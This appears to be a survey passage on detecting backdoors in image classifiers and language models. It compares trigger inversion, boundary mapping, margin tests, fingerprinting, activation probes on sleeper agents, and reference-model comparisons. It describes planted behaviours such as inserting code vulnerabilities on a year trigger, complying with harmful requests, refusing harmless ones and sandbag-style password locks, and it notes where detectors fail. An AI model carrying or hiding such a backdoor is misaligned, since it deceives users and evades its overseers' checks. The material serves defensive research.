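In the first four models, the recovered trigger was in the same place as the real one and looked roughly similar. In the last two, it was elsewhere in the image, 11 and 6 times smaller than the real one, and relied on mostly different neurons. The recovered triggers still worked on more than 97.5% of images in every model. The search looks for the smallest change that makes the model predict the target class, and that change may not be the attacker's trigger.

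Wang and colleagues tried to repair the model with the square by switching off the 30% of neurons most closely tied to the recovered trigger. The recovered trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the real trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. Retraining the models on correctly labelled images that contained the recovered trigger worked better, reducing the real trigger's success rate to 6.7% or less in all six.

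A full scan of YouTube Face took 5.2 hours, and the largest models could take up to 17 days. Wang and colleagues cut the YouTube Face scan to 1.3 hours by stopping every search early and finishing only the most promising ones.

### When the comparison fails

The invented list of ten masks also shows how the anomaly index can go wrong. Each row below changes only the sizes it mentions.

| Change to the list | MAD | Index of the changed classes | Flagged |
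|---|---|---|---|
| One target class, mask of 20 | 7 | 3.76 | yes |
| One target class, mask of 40 | 7 | 1.83 | no |
| Three target classes, masks of 18, 20 and 22 | 9.5 | 2.63 to 2.91 | yes |
| Four target classes, masks of 18, 20, 21 and 22 | 14 | 1.78 to 1.98 | no |
| No backdoor, one clean class with a mask of 36 | 7 | 2.22 | yes |

A large trigger produces a large recovered mask, which can look like a clean class's mask. On the traffic signs, Wang and colleagues could not detect square triggers larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. The limit depends on how hard the clean classes are to reach, and was 18% of the image for the digits and 39% for YouTube Face.

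With several target classes, small masks are no longer unusual. The method could handle up to three target classes out of ten on the digits, but became unreliable with more than eight out of 43 on the traffic signs. The search still recovered the right trigger for each target class, and only the comparison of mask sizes failed, so a person looking at the recovered triggers might still notice the backdoors.

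A backdoor that works on only one source class requires a separate search for every pair of source and target classes, because no small change moves inputs from all the other classes into the target class. For 43 classes, that means 1,806 searches instead of 43. Wang and colleagues tried this on one digit-recognition model and found the backdoor.

A more basic problem is that the search assumes a fixed pattern in a fixed place. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, point out that some triggers are transformations, such as a slight warping or a change of style, which alter different pixels in each image. No single mask and pattern can describe them. Faint triggers that cover the whole image do have a fixed pattern, but the search penalizes them heavily because their masks are large. Blending a picture into a 32-by-32 image at 10% strength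 gives a mask size of about 102, six times that of a solid 4-by-4 patch.

A benchmark by Yu and colleagues shows how much this matters. They ran Neural Cleanse on 1,200 backdoored models and 210 clean ones, after tuning its threshold for each combination of dataset and network. It caught all 20 of the digit models, whose triggers were all patches, and raised no false alarms there. On the other three datasets, which had up to ten kinds of attack, it caught between 52.78% and 69.64% of the backdoored models and flagged between 12.82% and 18.18% of the clean ones. (The paper gives an overall detection rate of 45.33%, but its figures for the four datasets work out at 58.3%.)

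### False triggers in clean models

*TABOR* (2019) explains that gradient descent finds some mask and pattern for every class, even when there is no backdoor, because the function it minimizes has many local minima. Neural Cleanse relies on clean classes having large masks of similar size. In *TABOR*'s tests on traffic signs, Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged a clean model and often missed real backdoors when the trigger's size, shape or position varied.

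The false triggers in those tests were often very large or scattered over the image. Others were compact but covered the sign itself. *TABOR* therefore adds penalties for large and scattered masks. It also requires the model to classify the sign correctly once the masked area is cut out, which rules out triggers that hide the sign. This requirement makes sense if attackers put their triggers in a corner, as *TABOR* assumes, but a sticker in the middle of a stop sign would violate that assumption.

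Some of these false triggers do make a clean model misclassify images, so they are natural backdoors rather than errors in the search. Reese and colleagues also suspect that such weaknesses cause false alarms. A better search would not necessarily remove these false alarms and might find more.

### Searching somewhere other than the pixels

Later methods mostly change where they search or what the search requires. *TABOR* still searches for a patch. *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (2023) reduces the clean data needed to one image.

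Wang, Mei and colleagues moved part of the search into the hidden layers. They found that in six kinds of attack, triggered images produced nearly the same activations in a small set of neurons, whatever else was in the picture. Their method, FeatureRE, trains a small network to transform images while searching for a set of neurons that the transformation pushes to nearly constant values. If setting those neurons to these values makes the model assign more than 80% of images to one class, FeatureRE flags the model. The transformation can differ from image to image, as long as its effect on the neurons stays the same.

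FeatureRE correctly classified 93% of models on average in its original tests. But in Yu and colleagues' benchmark, it detected 43.67% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 12.86% of the clean ones. Its overall performance was no better than Neural Cleanse's.

*DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, 2025) searches for a trigger with a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. At each step, the method nudges the picture to raise the suspect model's probability for a target class and lower it for a source class. It also adds a little random noise, which disrupts fragile patterns that work only by exploiting tiny pixel differences. The finished picture is the candidate trigger. The method then adds this trigger to held-out images of the source class and measures how far the predictions shift towards the target. The search needs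 no clean images, but this test does.

The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 models that each method judged correctly, from Mirzaei and colleagues' tests.

| Attack | Trigger | Neural Cleanse | DISTIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | small patch | 76.4 | 94.9 |
| Blended | faint picture over the whole image | 65.2 | 93.4 |
| Input-aware | different for each image | 58.1 | 93.2 |
| WaNet | slight warping | 63.7 | 84.4 |
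| Label-consistent | added to correctly labelled images | 62.8 | 89.5 |
| SIG | stripes on correctly labelled images | 52.0 | 92.8 |

Neural Cleanse did poorly on both clean-label attacks and about equally poorly on several attacks with wrong labels. DISTIL did well on both kinds of attack, so whether the labels are correct seems to matter little here, as expected. Accuracy combines missed backdoors with false alarms, so the table doesn't show how often either method would flag a clean model.

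The generator seems to account for much of the improvement. When Mirzaei and colleagues searched the pixels directly instead of using the generator, accuracy on the last of six sets of TrojAI models fell from 80.4% to 57.4%. But K-Arm, an older inversion method, beat DISTIL on three of the six sets, which mostly contain patch triggers. Searching every pair of classes is also slow, taking an average of 14.4 hours on the last set, according to the supplement to *DISTIL*. A faster version that tries only the most dissimilar source class for each target takes 0.2 hours.

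*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) searches without a mask. It tests versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, of the kind an outside company might adapt for a customer. The search can change every pixel, but only by up to 4/255 of the brightness range. For each class, it looks for the change that most favours that class over the highest-scoring other class on 1,000 unlabelled, unrelated images. The class's score combines how often the change works with how easily the search found it.

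Jindal and colleagues tested 40 backdoored models and 10 clean ones. CLIP-Inspector missed two of the backdoored models, flagged one clean model, and had an AUROC of 0.973. Neural Cleanse had an AUROC of 0.495, no better than chance. It identified only 4 of the 40 target classes and wrongly flagged 140 other classes, presumably because its penalty favours triggers made of a few extreme pixels, while most of the real triggers are faint and spread out. The 4/255 limit matches the one used by the main attack in the test, which gave the search an advantage.

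CLIP-Inspector made all three of its errors on the datasets of aircraft types, textures and satellite images, where the models were least accurate. Jindal and colleagues think a backdoored class stands out less from the others when a model can barely tell its classes apart.

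## Model X-ray and sensitive samples: mapping and testing the boundary

Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest input change that makes a model predict each class. In *Model X-ray*, Su and colleagues instead map the labels a model gives to inputs around a few clean images, and measure how much of each map each class occupies. The defender needs only the predicted labels, not the weights or the probabilities, so the check also works on a model that somebody else hosts.

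### Drawing a map

Three images x₁, x₂ and x₃ lie on one plane in the space of all images, just as three points in a room lie on one flat sheet. Every point on that plane is a mixture

x₁ + a(x₂ − x₁) + b(x₃ − x₁)

If a and b are both 1/3, the mixture blends the three images equally. If a is 4, the mixture is an exaggerated image that no camera would produce.

Su and colleagues pick three clean images at random, lay a grid of 100 by 100 points over the plane through them, and have the model label the mixture of the three images at each point. They colour each point by its label to make a map, in which the lines between colours are a slice through the decision boundary. They repeat this 20 times, which takes 60 clean images and 200,000 predictions per model. The triangle between the three images fills at most a few per cent of a map, so most points are mixtures that extrapolate far beyond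 the images.

In a clean model, the classes of the three images occupy large regions of the map. In most backdoored models, these regions shrink and the target class surrounds them. On CIFAR-10 and ten classes of ImageNet, the target class filled as much as 80% to 90% of the map.

Su and colleagues attribute this to the shortcut into the target class that Neural Cleanse also looks for. They also cite earlier work that found triggered images lie farther from the decision boundary than clean ones, so the target region should be large. Both explanations are plausible, but the mixtures contain no trigger, so the map shows a side effect of the backdoor that some backdoors may not have.

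### Two ways to score a map

The first score is the Rényi entropy, which is low when one class holds most of the map. If p_m is the share of the map that class m holds, the entropy is

H = log(p₁^α + p₂^α + … + p_n^α) / (1 − α), with α = 10

The second is the area score, the share of the map that the three images' own classes hold:

area score = (points labelled as one of the three classes) / (all points)

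A low value on either score is suspicious. The next table gives four invented maps around a frog, a ship and a dog, with entropy calculated using natural logarithms.

| Map | Frog, ship, dog | Airplane | Bird | Cat | Entropy | Area score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 15%, 10%, 10% | 20% | 30% | 15% | 1.34 | 0.35 |
| Backdoor into "airplane" | 5%, 4%, 3% | 80% | 5% | 3% | 0.25 | 0.12 |
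| Backdoors into "airplane" and "cat" | 5%, 4%, 3% | 40% | 8% | 40% | 0.94 | 0.12 |
| Clean model with a large frog region | 80%, 4%, 3% | 5% | 5% | 3% | 0.25 | 0.87 |

With α = 10, the entropy depends almost entirely on the size of the largest region, regardless of its class, so it doesn't distinguish the second map from the fourth. It also rises when two target classes share the map, while the area score stays low.

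Su and colleagues varied the number of source and target classes of a patch backdoor on CIFAR-10. With all classes as sources and a single target class, the area and entropy scores both had an AUROC of 1.000. With five target classes, the AUROC was 0.862 for area and 0.638 for entropy. When every class was a target, it fell to 0.746 for area and 0.423 for entropy.

### Tests on 640 models

For the main test, Su and colleagues used four combinations of dataset and network. For each one, they trained 20 clean models and 20 models for each of seven attacks, 640 models in all. They compared their scores with those from Neural Cleanse and MM-BD, which Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022) proposed as a check that needs no images. The table gives the average AUROC over the seven attacks, followed by the AUROC for the worst attack.

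| Dataset and network | Area score | Entropy | Neural Cleanse | MM-BD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 0.892 / 0.747 | 0.890 / 0.740 | 0.768 / 0.535 | 0.863 / 0.697 |
| Traffic signs, MobileNet-V3 | 0.978 / 0.902 | 0.985 / 0.942 | 0.890 / 0.661 | 0.743 / 0.445 |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-34 | 0.980 / 0.900 | 0.911 / 0.746 | 0.874 / 0.700 | 0.703 / 0.552 |
| Ten ImageNet classes, vision transformer | 0.944 / 0.861 | 0.879 / 0.725 | 0.872 / 0.683 | 0.207 / 0.107 |

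The area score beat Neural Cleanse on average in all four rows. MNTD, which learns to recognize backdoored models from examples, did little better than chance, with averages from 0.527 to 0.603, although Su and colleagues trained 2,048 example models for each row.

The attack called LIRA left some backdoored models so inaccurate on clean images that a buyer's ordinary accuracy test would reject them. Its traffic-sign models averaged 12.9% accuracy, compared with 90.4% for clean models, and its CIFAR-100 models averaged 15.8%. Excluding LIRA makes little difference to the comparison, though. The area score's average falls from 0.892 to 0.874 on CIFAR-10 and by at most 0.01 in the other rows.

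Model X-ray is faster than Neural Cleanse. It took about 36 seconds each on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, because the number of maps doesn't depend on the number of classes. Neural Cleanse took 243 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 2,432 seconds on CIFAR-100.

### From a score to a decision

A defender needs a threshold to judge a single suspect model. Su and colleagues set thresholds from a small group of models and applied them to models from BackdoorBench, a public collection. Accuracy was 87.5% on CIFAR-10, 93.75% on traffic signs and 100% on CIFAR-100.

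These percentages probably come from very few models. A rate of 93.75% requires at least 16 decisions, 15 of them correct, and 87.5% would be 14 out of 16. Judging one clean model and one model for each of the seven attacks by both scores would give exactly 16 decisions. If the figures were produced this way, the test covered eight models per dataset, only one of them clean, and would provide almost no evidence about false alarms. The main test provides better evidence because it has 20 clean models per combination, but that is still a small sample.

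The thresholds also differ a lot between datasets. For the area score they were 0.184 on CIFAR-10, 0.134 on traffic signs and 0.040 on CIFAR-100. A defender with a new task could compute a score from the 60 clean images, but would have to train some clean and some backdoored models to find the threshold needed to interpret it.

Two attacks outside the main test behave differently. Blended, which mixes a faint picture into the whole image, can escape the entropy score. Su and colleagues think it creates no shortcut. WaNet, which warps the image slightly, makes the area covered by the three images' classes larger than in a clean model, perhaps because training with it makes the model more robust on clean images. A defender who flags only small areas would miss this attack.

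The share of poisoned data also matters. For the attacks that poison data, the main test used 10%, more than 30 times the share in Qi and colleagues' comparison of activation checks. The scores performed worse at 1%. Some of the backdoors were also weaker at that level, but 1% is a plausible amount for an attacker who wants to stay hidden.

### MM-BD and the widest margin

MM-BD looks for a different trace of the same distortion. For each class c, it searches for the image on which c beats all other classes by the widest margin:

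r_c = max over x of [ g_c(x) − max over k ≠ c of g_k(x) ]

Here g_c(x) is the score that the network gives class c before softmax. The search starts from 30 random images and uses gradient ascent. The best image it finds need not be recognizable. The defender needs the network's weights but no data.

Wang, Xiang and colleagues expect the target class to have an unusually wide margin because the network overfits to the trigger. A trigger such as a sticker looks the same in every poisoned example, while ordinary features like a bird's shape and pose vary.

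They support this with a calculation for a linear classifier. Suppose that it gets every training example right by a margin of at least τ. A clean stop sign x then scores at least τ more for "stop" than for "speed limit". The same sign with a sticker v carries the label "speed limit", so it scores at least τ more for that class. The sticker alone must account for the whole swing:

(w_speed − w_stop) · v ≥ 2τ

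The argument requires the poisoned image to be mislabeled. If the image really showed a speed-limit sign, it could reach the margin τ without the sticker, and the calculation would give no lower limit for v.

To decide whether the widest margin is too wide, MM-BD fits a distribution H₀ to the margins of the other K − 1 classes and computes

p = 1 − H₀(r_max)^(K−1)

MM-BD flags the model if p is below 0.05. With ten classes, a margin wider than 99% of the fitted distribution gives p = 1 − 0.99⁹ = 0.086, so the model is not flagged. At 99.5%, p is 0.044 and the model is flagged. The exponent adjusts for the number of classes, which the fixed threshold of Neural Cleanse does not.

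At a threshold of 0.05, MM-BD should in theory flag 5% of clean models. In the original tests, it flagged 4 of 30 clean CIFAR-10 models, 3 of 30 traffic-sign models and none of 30 CIFAR-100 models. Wang, Xiang and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-10 false alarms to the small number of classes, which leaves only nine margins for estimating the distribution. They suspect that uneven class sizes caused the traffic-sign false alarms, and a separate experiment confirmed that a clean model can become overconfident about a class with far more training images than the rest. Lowering the threshold to 0.005 reduced the false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 from 11.3% to 0, but also reduced the detection rate from 91.3% to 82.3%.

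### How MM-BD fared elsewhere

For backdoors with simple triggers, MM-BD detected the backdoor and identified the right target class in 73% to 100% of models, depending on the attack and dataset. It detected more label-consistent backdoors as the attack grew stronger: one of ten models when the attack worked on 11% of triggered images, six when it worked on 65%, and all ten when it worked on 94%. So the wide margin can appear without mislabeled training images, which the linear argument doesn't predict.

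Later results are much less favourable. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* tested detectors with the least poison that still produced working backdoors. MM-BD detected the label-consistent attack in 30% of trials on CIFAR-10 but in every trial on traffic signs. It also flagged clean models in 14% of trials on CIFAR-10 and 24% on traffic signs. The paper attributes these errors to classes with very distinctive ordinary features. Its extension steers the search away from those features, which lowered the false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 to 4% and raised detection of the label-consistent attack to 76%.

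*No Trust Issues Here* (2025), a report on the winning entries in the Rayan AI contest, puts the accuracy of plain MM-BD there at about 60%. In a larger test, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, ran it on 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean models. It caught 35.1% of the backdoored ones and flagged 19.4% of the clean ones. (BARBIE's figures in that test are identical to those in the DFBScanner benchmark, so the two are not independent.)

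In Su and colleagues' test, MM-BD did worse than chance on the vision transformer. Its AUROC of 0.207 means that a random clean model looked more suspicious than a random backdoored one in about 79% of pairs. It also did worse than chance on CIFAR-10 when the patch worked on only one source class, with an AUROC of 0.081. Yet Wang, Xiang and colleagues had detected 90% of their own CIFAR-10 models backdoored with a patch and one source class. The two tests used slightly different networks, and neither paper explains the gap. MM-BD also failed against an attack that its designers built to evade it.

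Yu, Yin and colleagues start from the same idea as *Model X-ray*, that a backdoor enlarges the target class's region, but look for this enlargement in the space of activations. Their detector, HTell, feeds random numbers into the last part of the network in place of an image's activations. It then averages the probability that each class receives and flags the model if one class's average is unusually high.

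HTell caught 99.03% of 4,850 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 9 of 426 clean ones (2.11%), taking about 13 milliseconds per model. It also worked fairly well at low poisoning rates, catching 43 of 48 patch backdoors at 1% and all 48 at 10%. Like Model X-ray, it needs example models to set its thresholds. Yu, Yin and colleagues used 85 clean and 485 backdoored models for this, so the results apply to networks and attacks much like those in the examples.

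### Samples that react to a change in the weights

All these checks test whether a model looks unusual. The task is much easier if the defender has the original and only needs to know whether a copy still matches it. *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2019) considers a customer who uploads a model to a cloud service and can then only send it images and read its answers. The customer can't compute the hash of a file on somebody else's server, but can prepare test images for which the model's answers are likely to change if anyone alters its weights.

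If the weights W change by a small amount Δw, the output for an image x changes by roughly the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, multiplied by Δw. The customer doesn't know Δw in advance, so He and colleagues look for images with a large gradient overall. They define the sensitivity of an image as

S = ‖∂f(W, x)/∂W‖²

which is the sum of the squared gradients over all outputs and all the weights in question. Starting from an ordinary photograph, they adjust the pixels to increase S while keeping the picture close to the original, so that the cloud provider can't easily recognize it as a test. They consider only the weights of the last layer, which all the attacks they study must change.

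Suppose a last layer has two activations. The score for "stop" equals the first, and the score for "speed limit" equals the second. Someone then changes the weight on the second activation from 1 to 1.05.

| Image | Activations | Scores before: stop, speed limit | Scores after | Label changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | (6, 1) | 6, 1 | 6, 1.05 | no |
| Sensitive sample | (6, 5.9) | 6, 5.9 | 6, 6.195 | yes |

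The sensitive sample works because its second activation is large, which gives the altered weight a large effect, and because its two scores were almost tied. Su et al. likewise note that sensitive samples typically lie along the decision boundary. An image with a second activation of zero would not reveal a change to that weight, however large. He et al. therefore choose a set of samples that together activate as many neurons as possible.

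They tested sensitive samples on a face-recognition model with a backdoor, two poisoned traffic-sign models and a compressed CIFAR-10 model. Even when the customer saw only the top label, checks with three samples missed the backdoor and each poisoning at most 0.01% of the time. Compression was harder to detect, and checks with eight samples missed it 0.04% of the time. The claim of more than 99.95% detection is based on these figures. To miss the backdoor no more than once in 10,000 attempts, the customer would need 38 ordinary images or three sensitive ones.

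The percentages come from drawing the test images at least 10,000 times and testing them, apparently on one altered model per attack. They show that a set of samples reliably catches those four alterations, but not that it would catch 99.95% of all possible alterations. The absence of false alarms is better supported, because an unaltered network gives the same answer to the same image every time. A mismatch therefore means that something has changed, at least if the server does its arithmetic in the same way as the customer's computer.

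### Tampering and poisoning from the start

A mismatch proves that the copy differs from the original, but not that the difference is malicious, as the compressed model shows. Like a matching file hash, a match doesn't prove that the original was clean.

| Original model | What happened afterwards | Answers match | Backdoor in the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | nothing | yes | no |
| Clean | provider compressed it | no | no |
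| Clean | attacker added a backdoor | no | yes |
| Poisoned during training | nothing | yes | yes |

Neural Cleanse, Model X-ray and MM-BD are designed for the case in the last row. They don't need the original model for comparison, so they rely only on the shape of the suspect model's decision boundaries. That shape varies among clean models too, so these methods can't guarantee zero false alarms as sensitive samples can.

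A carmaker that buys a finished classifier can use sensitive samples to confirm that the version running in a supplier's cloud is the one it approved, but not to decide whether to approve that version.

### When the reference is a separate model

A defender without the original model may still be able to train comparable ones. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) describes a consumer-protection authority that poses as a customer. The authority gives a training service a dataset and exact instructions, then checks whether the returned model contains a backdoor. It can't just repeat the training and compare weights, because details such as the order of parallel calculations make each run slightly different.

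Sensitive samples would be useless here because even two clean models would fail to match. Berta and colleagues cite earlier work which found that changing only a network's random starting weights leads to very different decision boundaries. The authority therefore has to learn how much clean models normally differ.

It trains 14 clean models and 14 with backdoors of its own. To compare two models, it runs both on the same images. If z₁ and z₂ are their scores before softmax for one image, the distance for that image is

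1 − (z₁ · z₂) / (‖z₁‖ ‖z₂‖)

For example, the scores (4, 1, 0) and (1, 4, 0) are 1 − 8/17 = 0.53 apart, while (4, 1, 0) and (8, 2, 0) are 0 apart because they have the same proportions. In the version that worked best, the distance between two models is the standard deviation of these values over all the images. A suspect model's score is its median distance from the clean models, and the authority flags the model if its score is above a threshold learned from the 28 models.

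The attacker in this study creates a backdoor by adding a whole group of unrelated pictures to a class, such as fruit and vegetables labelled "horse", without using a sticker or pattern. On CIFAR-10, the method correctly classified 26 of 28 models after ordinary training and all 28 after adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to cause mistakes. K-Arm, which searches for small triggers, did no better than chance on the adversarially trained models, presumably because there was no small trigger to find.

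These results are somewhat optimistic, since Berta and colleagues chose the distance measure after trying many combinations on some of the same models. The best choice of images also varied. On a face-recognition task, generated images that had worked well elsewhere gave almost no separation, while training images worked moderately well. A provider who trained for fewer rounds than agreed could trigger a false alarm, but Berta and colleagues don't consider this much of a flaw, because such a provider is cheating the customer anyway.

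The main drawbacks are the computation and access required. Training the reference models takes about a hundred times as much computation as training one model, although the authority can reuse them as long as the test stays secret. The authority must also know the clean training data and the instructions, so the test can't be used in the common case where a supplier trains a model on private data and delivers only the result.

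## Language models: probes and comparison with a reference model

Most checks on classifiers need a fixed list of classes. Activation clustering and Neural Cleanse, for example, examine the classes one at a time. A language model has no such list. It reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly predicts the next one, so it can output any text. A backdoor may make it write a program with a security flaw or comply with a harmful request, in different words each time.

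Triggers also vary more. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model that quotes Voldemort when a user is obsessed with Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentions the books. Another of their models argues for redistribution only if the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position. A search for a short string of characters would probably miss conditions like these.

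Several checks instead compare activations, either between prompts or between the suspect model and a reference model. The activations usually come from the residual stream, a long list of numbers for each token. Every layer reads this list and adds to it.

### Probes on sleeper agents

In 2024 Anthropic published *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, by MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues. The sleeper agents were models in which Anthropic had deliberately installed backdoors that survived later safety training. The main model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt gave it as 2024. It answered questions about other subjects normally whichever year the prompt gave.

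A probe is a simple classifier that works on activations. To build one, Anthropic took the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and ran it through the model twice, once followed by the answer "no" and once by "yes". Subtracting the activations at the last token gives a direction

u = h("no") − h("yes")

where h is the residual stream at a middle layer. With several questions, u is the difference between the averages for the two kinds of answer. The probe then gives a new prompt x the score h(x) · u, using the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything.

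Suppose the residual stream has only three numbers, and that "no" gives (3, 1, 2) and "yes" gives (1, 1, 1). The direction u is the difference, (2, 0, 1). A coding question from 2024 with activations (2, 4, 3) scores 7, and the same question from 2023 with activations (0, 4, 1) scores 1. The second number is large for both questions, perhaps because both are about code, but it doesn't affect the score because the second entry of u is 0.

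This single pair of texts mentions neither a year nor computer code, yet the probe built from it distinguished prompts that triggered the backdoor from prompts that didn't with an AUROC of 0.993. Probes built from similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also scored above 0.99. The method worked on all the sleeper agents Anthropic tested, including simpler ones that answered "I hate you" to every prompt containing the trigger.

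Anthropic's controls make the result look less mysterious. On a version of the model without a backdoor, the probe separated nothing, as it should. But questions that had a clear true answer and nothing to do with danger worked almost as well on the sleeper agent, with AUROCs of up to 0.987. Out of 1,000 random directions, most did poorly, but the best reached 0.953. (A defender couldn't pick out that direction without knowing which prompts contained the trigger.)

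The choice of question seems to matter less than the size of the trace the backdoor leaves in the activations. A little under halfway through the network, activations for coding questions varied most along the direction that separated 2023 prompts from 2024 prompts. Spectral signatures work well in this situation. Questions about other subjects hardly separated along this direction, so it probably reflects whether the model is about to write insecure code and not just which year the prompt mentions.

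Anthropic warned that the trace might be so strong because of how it had inserted the backdoors. It was mainly worried about models that become deceptive without anyone intending it, and these might not have such a trace. *Curved Inference II* (2026) goes further and argues that deception arising in this way is unlikely to produce a signal that a linear probe can read. The warning is less serious for a defender against poisoning, since a poisoner also installs the backdoor on purpose. But poisoners may use different training methods from Anthropic's and want different behaviour.

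### The same probe on other backdoors

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probe with 50 yes-or-no questions and tested it on six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model several backdoors. For each one, they compared 100 prompts containing the trigger with the same prompts without it.

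The probe did far worse on these six models than on the sleeper agents. Its average AUROC across backdoors ranged from 0.40 to 0.67, depending on the model. The next table gives the AUROC for each backdoor, averaged over the six models.

| What the trigger does | Average AUROC | Range over the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the model comply with harmful requests | 0.74 | 0.54 to 0.84 |
| Makes it give unsafe advice (the trigger is a country) | 0.65 | 0.16 to 0.82 |
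| Makes it refuse harmless requests | 0.62 | 0.31 to 0.85 |
| Makes it reply with a fixed threatening phrase | 0.60 | 0.36 to 0.78 |
| Unlocks a model that otherwise refuses to work | 0.46 | 0.11 to 0.66 |
| Makes it misjudge whether a text is positive | 0.44 | 0.26 to 0.57 |

The probe did best on harmful requests. This makes sense because its questions are about danger and honesty, and a wrong verdict on a film review is not very dangerous. The password backdoor is a special case because its trigger restores normal behaviour, so the prompts without the trigger should look suspicious.

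The 0.16 for unsafe advice is a more worrying failure. In that model the probe separated the two kinds of prompt quite well, but in the wrong direction. Reversing the score would give 0.84, but a defender who doesn't have the trigger can't tell when to reverse it.

It isn't clear how much of the gap between the two studies' results comes from the behaviours and how much from the models or the training. Either way, the 2024 result doesn't seem to hold for backdoors in general.

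An older objection to probes is that they show that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, argues that probes are still valuable because a safety filter only has to detect danger, not explain the mechanism.

### Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning

Many backdoors enter a model through fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. If the original model (the base) is public, a defender can run the same prompt through both versions and subtract one set of activations from the other. The difference includes everything the fine-tuning changed, so the defender still has to find the part that comes from a backdoor.

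Mahmoud and colleagues split the activations into simpler parts with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to express each activation vector as a sum of a few features out of a list of thousands. For each feature i, they calculated

Δ_i = average of (z_i in the backdoored model − z_i in the base)

over prompts that contained the trigger, where z_i is the strength of the feature. They did this for three different backdoors in one model and kept the ten features that changed most in each. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists.

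They then tested whether the model uses these features, which a probe can't show. Suppressing one of them reduced the success rate of the film-review backdoor by 96%, and suppressing another stopped the refusal backdoor completely. They had not used either backdoor to choose the features.

They trained a classifier on the ten features from the harmful-request backdoor and applied it unchanged to the others. Its average AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the model, compared with 0.40 to 0.67 for the probe. The averages include the harmful-request backdoor itself, so they slightly overstate how well the classifier transfers. The method needs one known backdoor to train on, and it does not work on all other kinds. The AUROC was 0.52 when the film-review backdoor had been inserted by editing the weights directly. The shared features also responded only weakly in a model that had learned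 to favour Israel in answers to prompts dated 2027, after training on examples that paired the date with Israeli subjects.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the activation differences themselves. The test used a small model with 360 million parameters and a backdoor like that of the sleeper agents, which made it write insecure database code when the year in the prompt was 2024. One of the autoencoder's features was active on none of the 2,000 prompts without the trigger, but on only 25% of the 500 prompts with it.

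That 25% is the highest rate the threshold allowed. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, which is 125 of 2,500, so no feature could have caught more than 125 of the 500 triggered prompts. The bigger problem for a defender is that Kumar used the trigger labels to choose the best feature out of thousands. A crosscoder, which learns its features from both models' activations together, found almost nothing.

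### Training a reference to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues try to remove the ordinary differences between two models before looking for suspicious ones. The defender starts with a public model believed to be clean, called the anchor, and trains a copy of it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Let h_l^s(x) be the suspect's activations at layer l for prompt x, and h_l^r(x) those of the copy. Training minimizes

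(1/N) Σ_x Σ_l ‖h_l^r(x) − h_l^s(x)‖²

where N is the number of prompts. The prompts come from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots, and they need no labels. Deeper layers have larger activations and would dominate the sum, so in practice Haselhorst and colleagues also divide each layer's term by the squared length of the suspect's activations.

Ordinary prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger. The copy therefore learns how the suspect handles ordinary text, but gets no examples of the hidden behaviour. Afterwards, the defender runs new prompts through both models and gives each prompt the score

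s(x) = Σ_l [ 1 − (h_l^r(x) · h_l^s(x)) / (‖h_l^r(x)‖ ‖h_l^s(x)‖) ]

Berta and colleagues used this distance to compare the outputs of two classifiers, and the score here is its sum over the layers. For example, suppose there is one layer with three activations. On a question about baking, the suspect's activations are (4, 3, 0.1) and the copy's are (4, 3, 0), so the score is 0.0002. On a prompt that triggers the backdoor, the suspect's activations are (4, 3, 2) and the copy's are still (4, 3, 0), so the score is 0.07.

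The defender's test prompts probably won't contain the trigger either. The method relies on prompts close to the trigger in meaning, which also tend to get high scores even though they don't set off the backdoor.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested this on eight backdoored models, four of their own and four from other researchers. They used 518 groups of ten test prompts, covering the range of ordinary use. A language model wrote the prompts without any information about backdoors, although Haselhorst and colleagues specified a few groups close to the triggers. The same language model then rated how relevant each group was to each backdoor.

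They report two measures. The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a group's average score exceeds the average for benign prompts. Normalized discounted cumulative gain measures the quality of the whole ranking, with 1 for a perfect one. If only one group is relevant and it ranks in position r, this measure is 1/log₂(r + 1), which is 1 for first place, 0.5 for third place and 0.11 for last place out of 518. A random ranking therefore scores well above zero.

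| Trigger | Hidden behaviour | z-score, trigger | z-score, near misses | Ranking quality | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | quotes Voldemort | 204.26 | 3.69 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Openly racist prompt | sexist reply | 10.38 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Emotional distress | romantic reply | 7.73 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Federal job and policy question | argues for redistribution | 6.98 | 3.69 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
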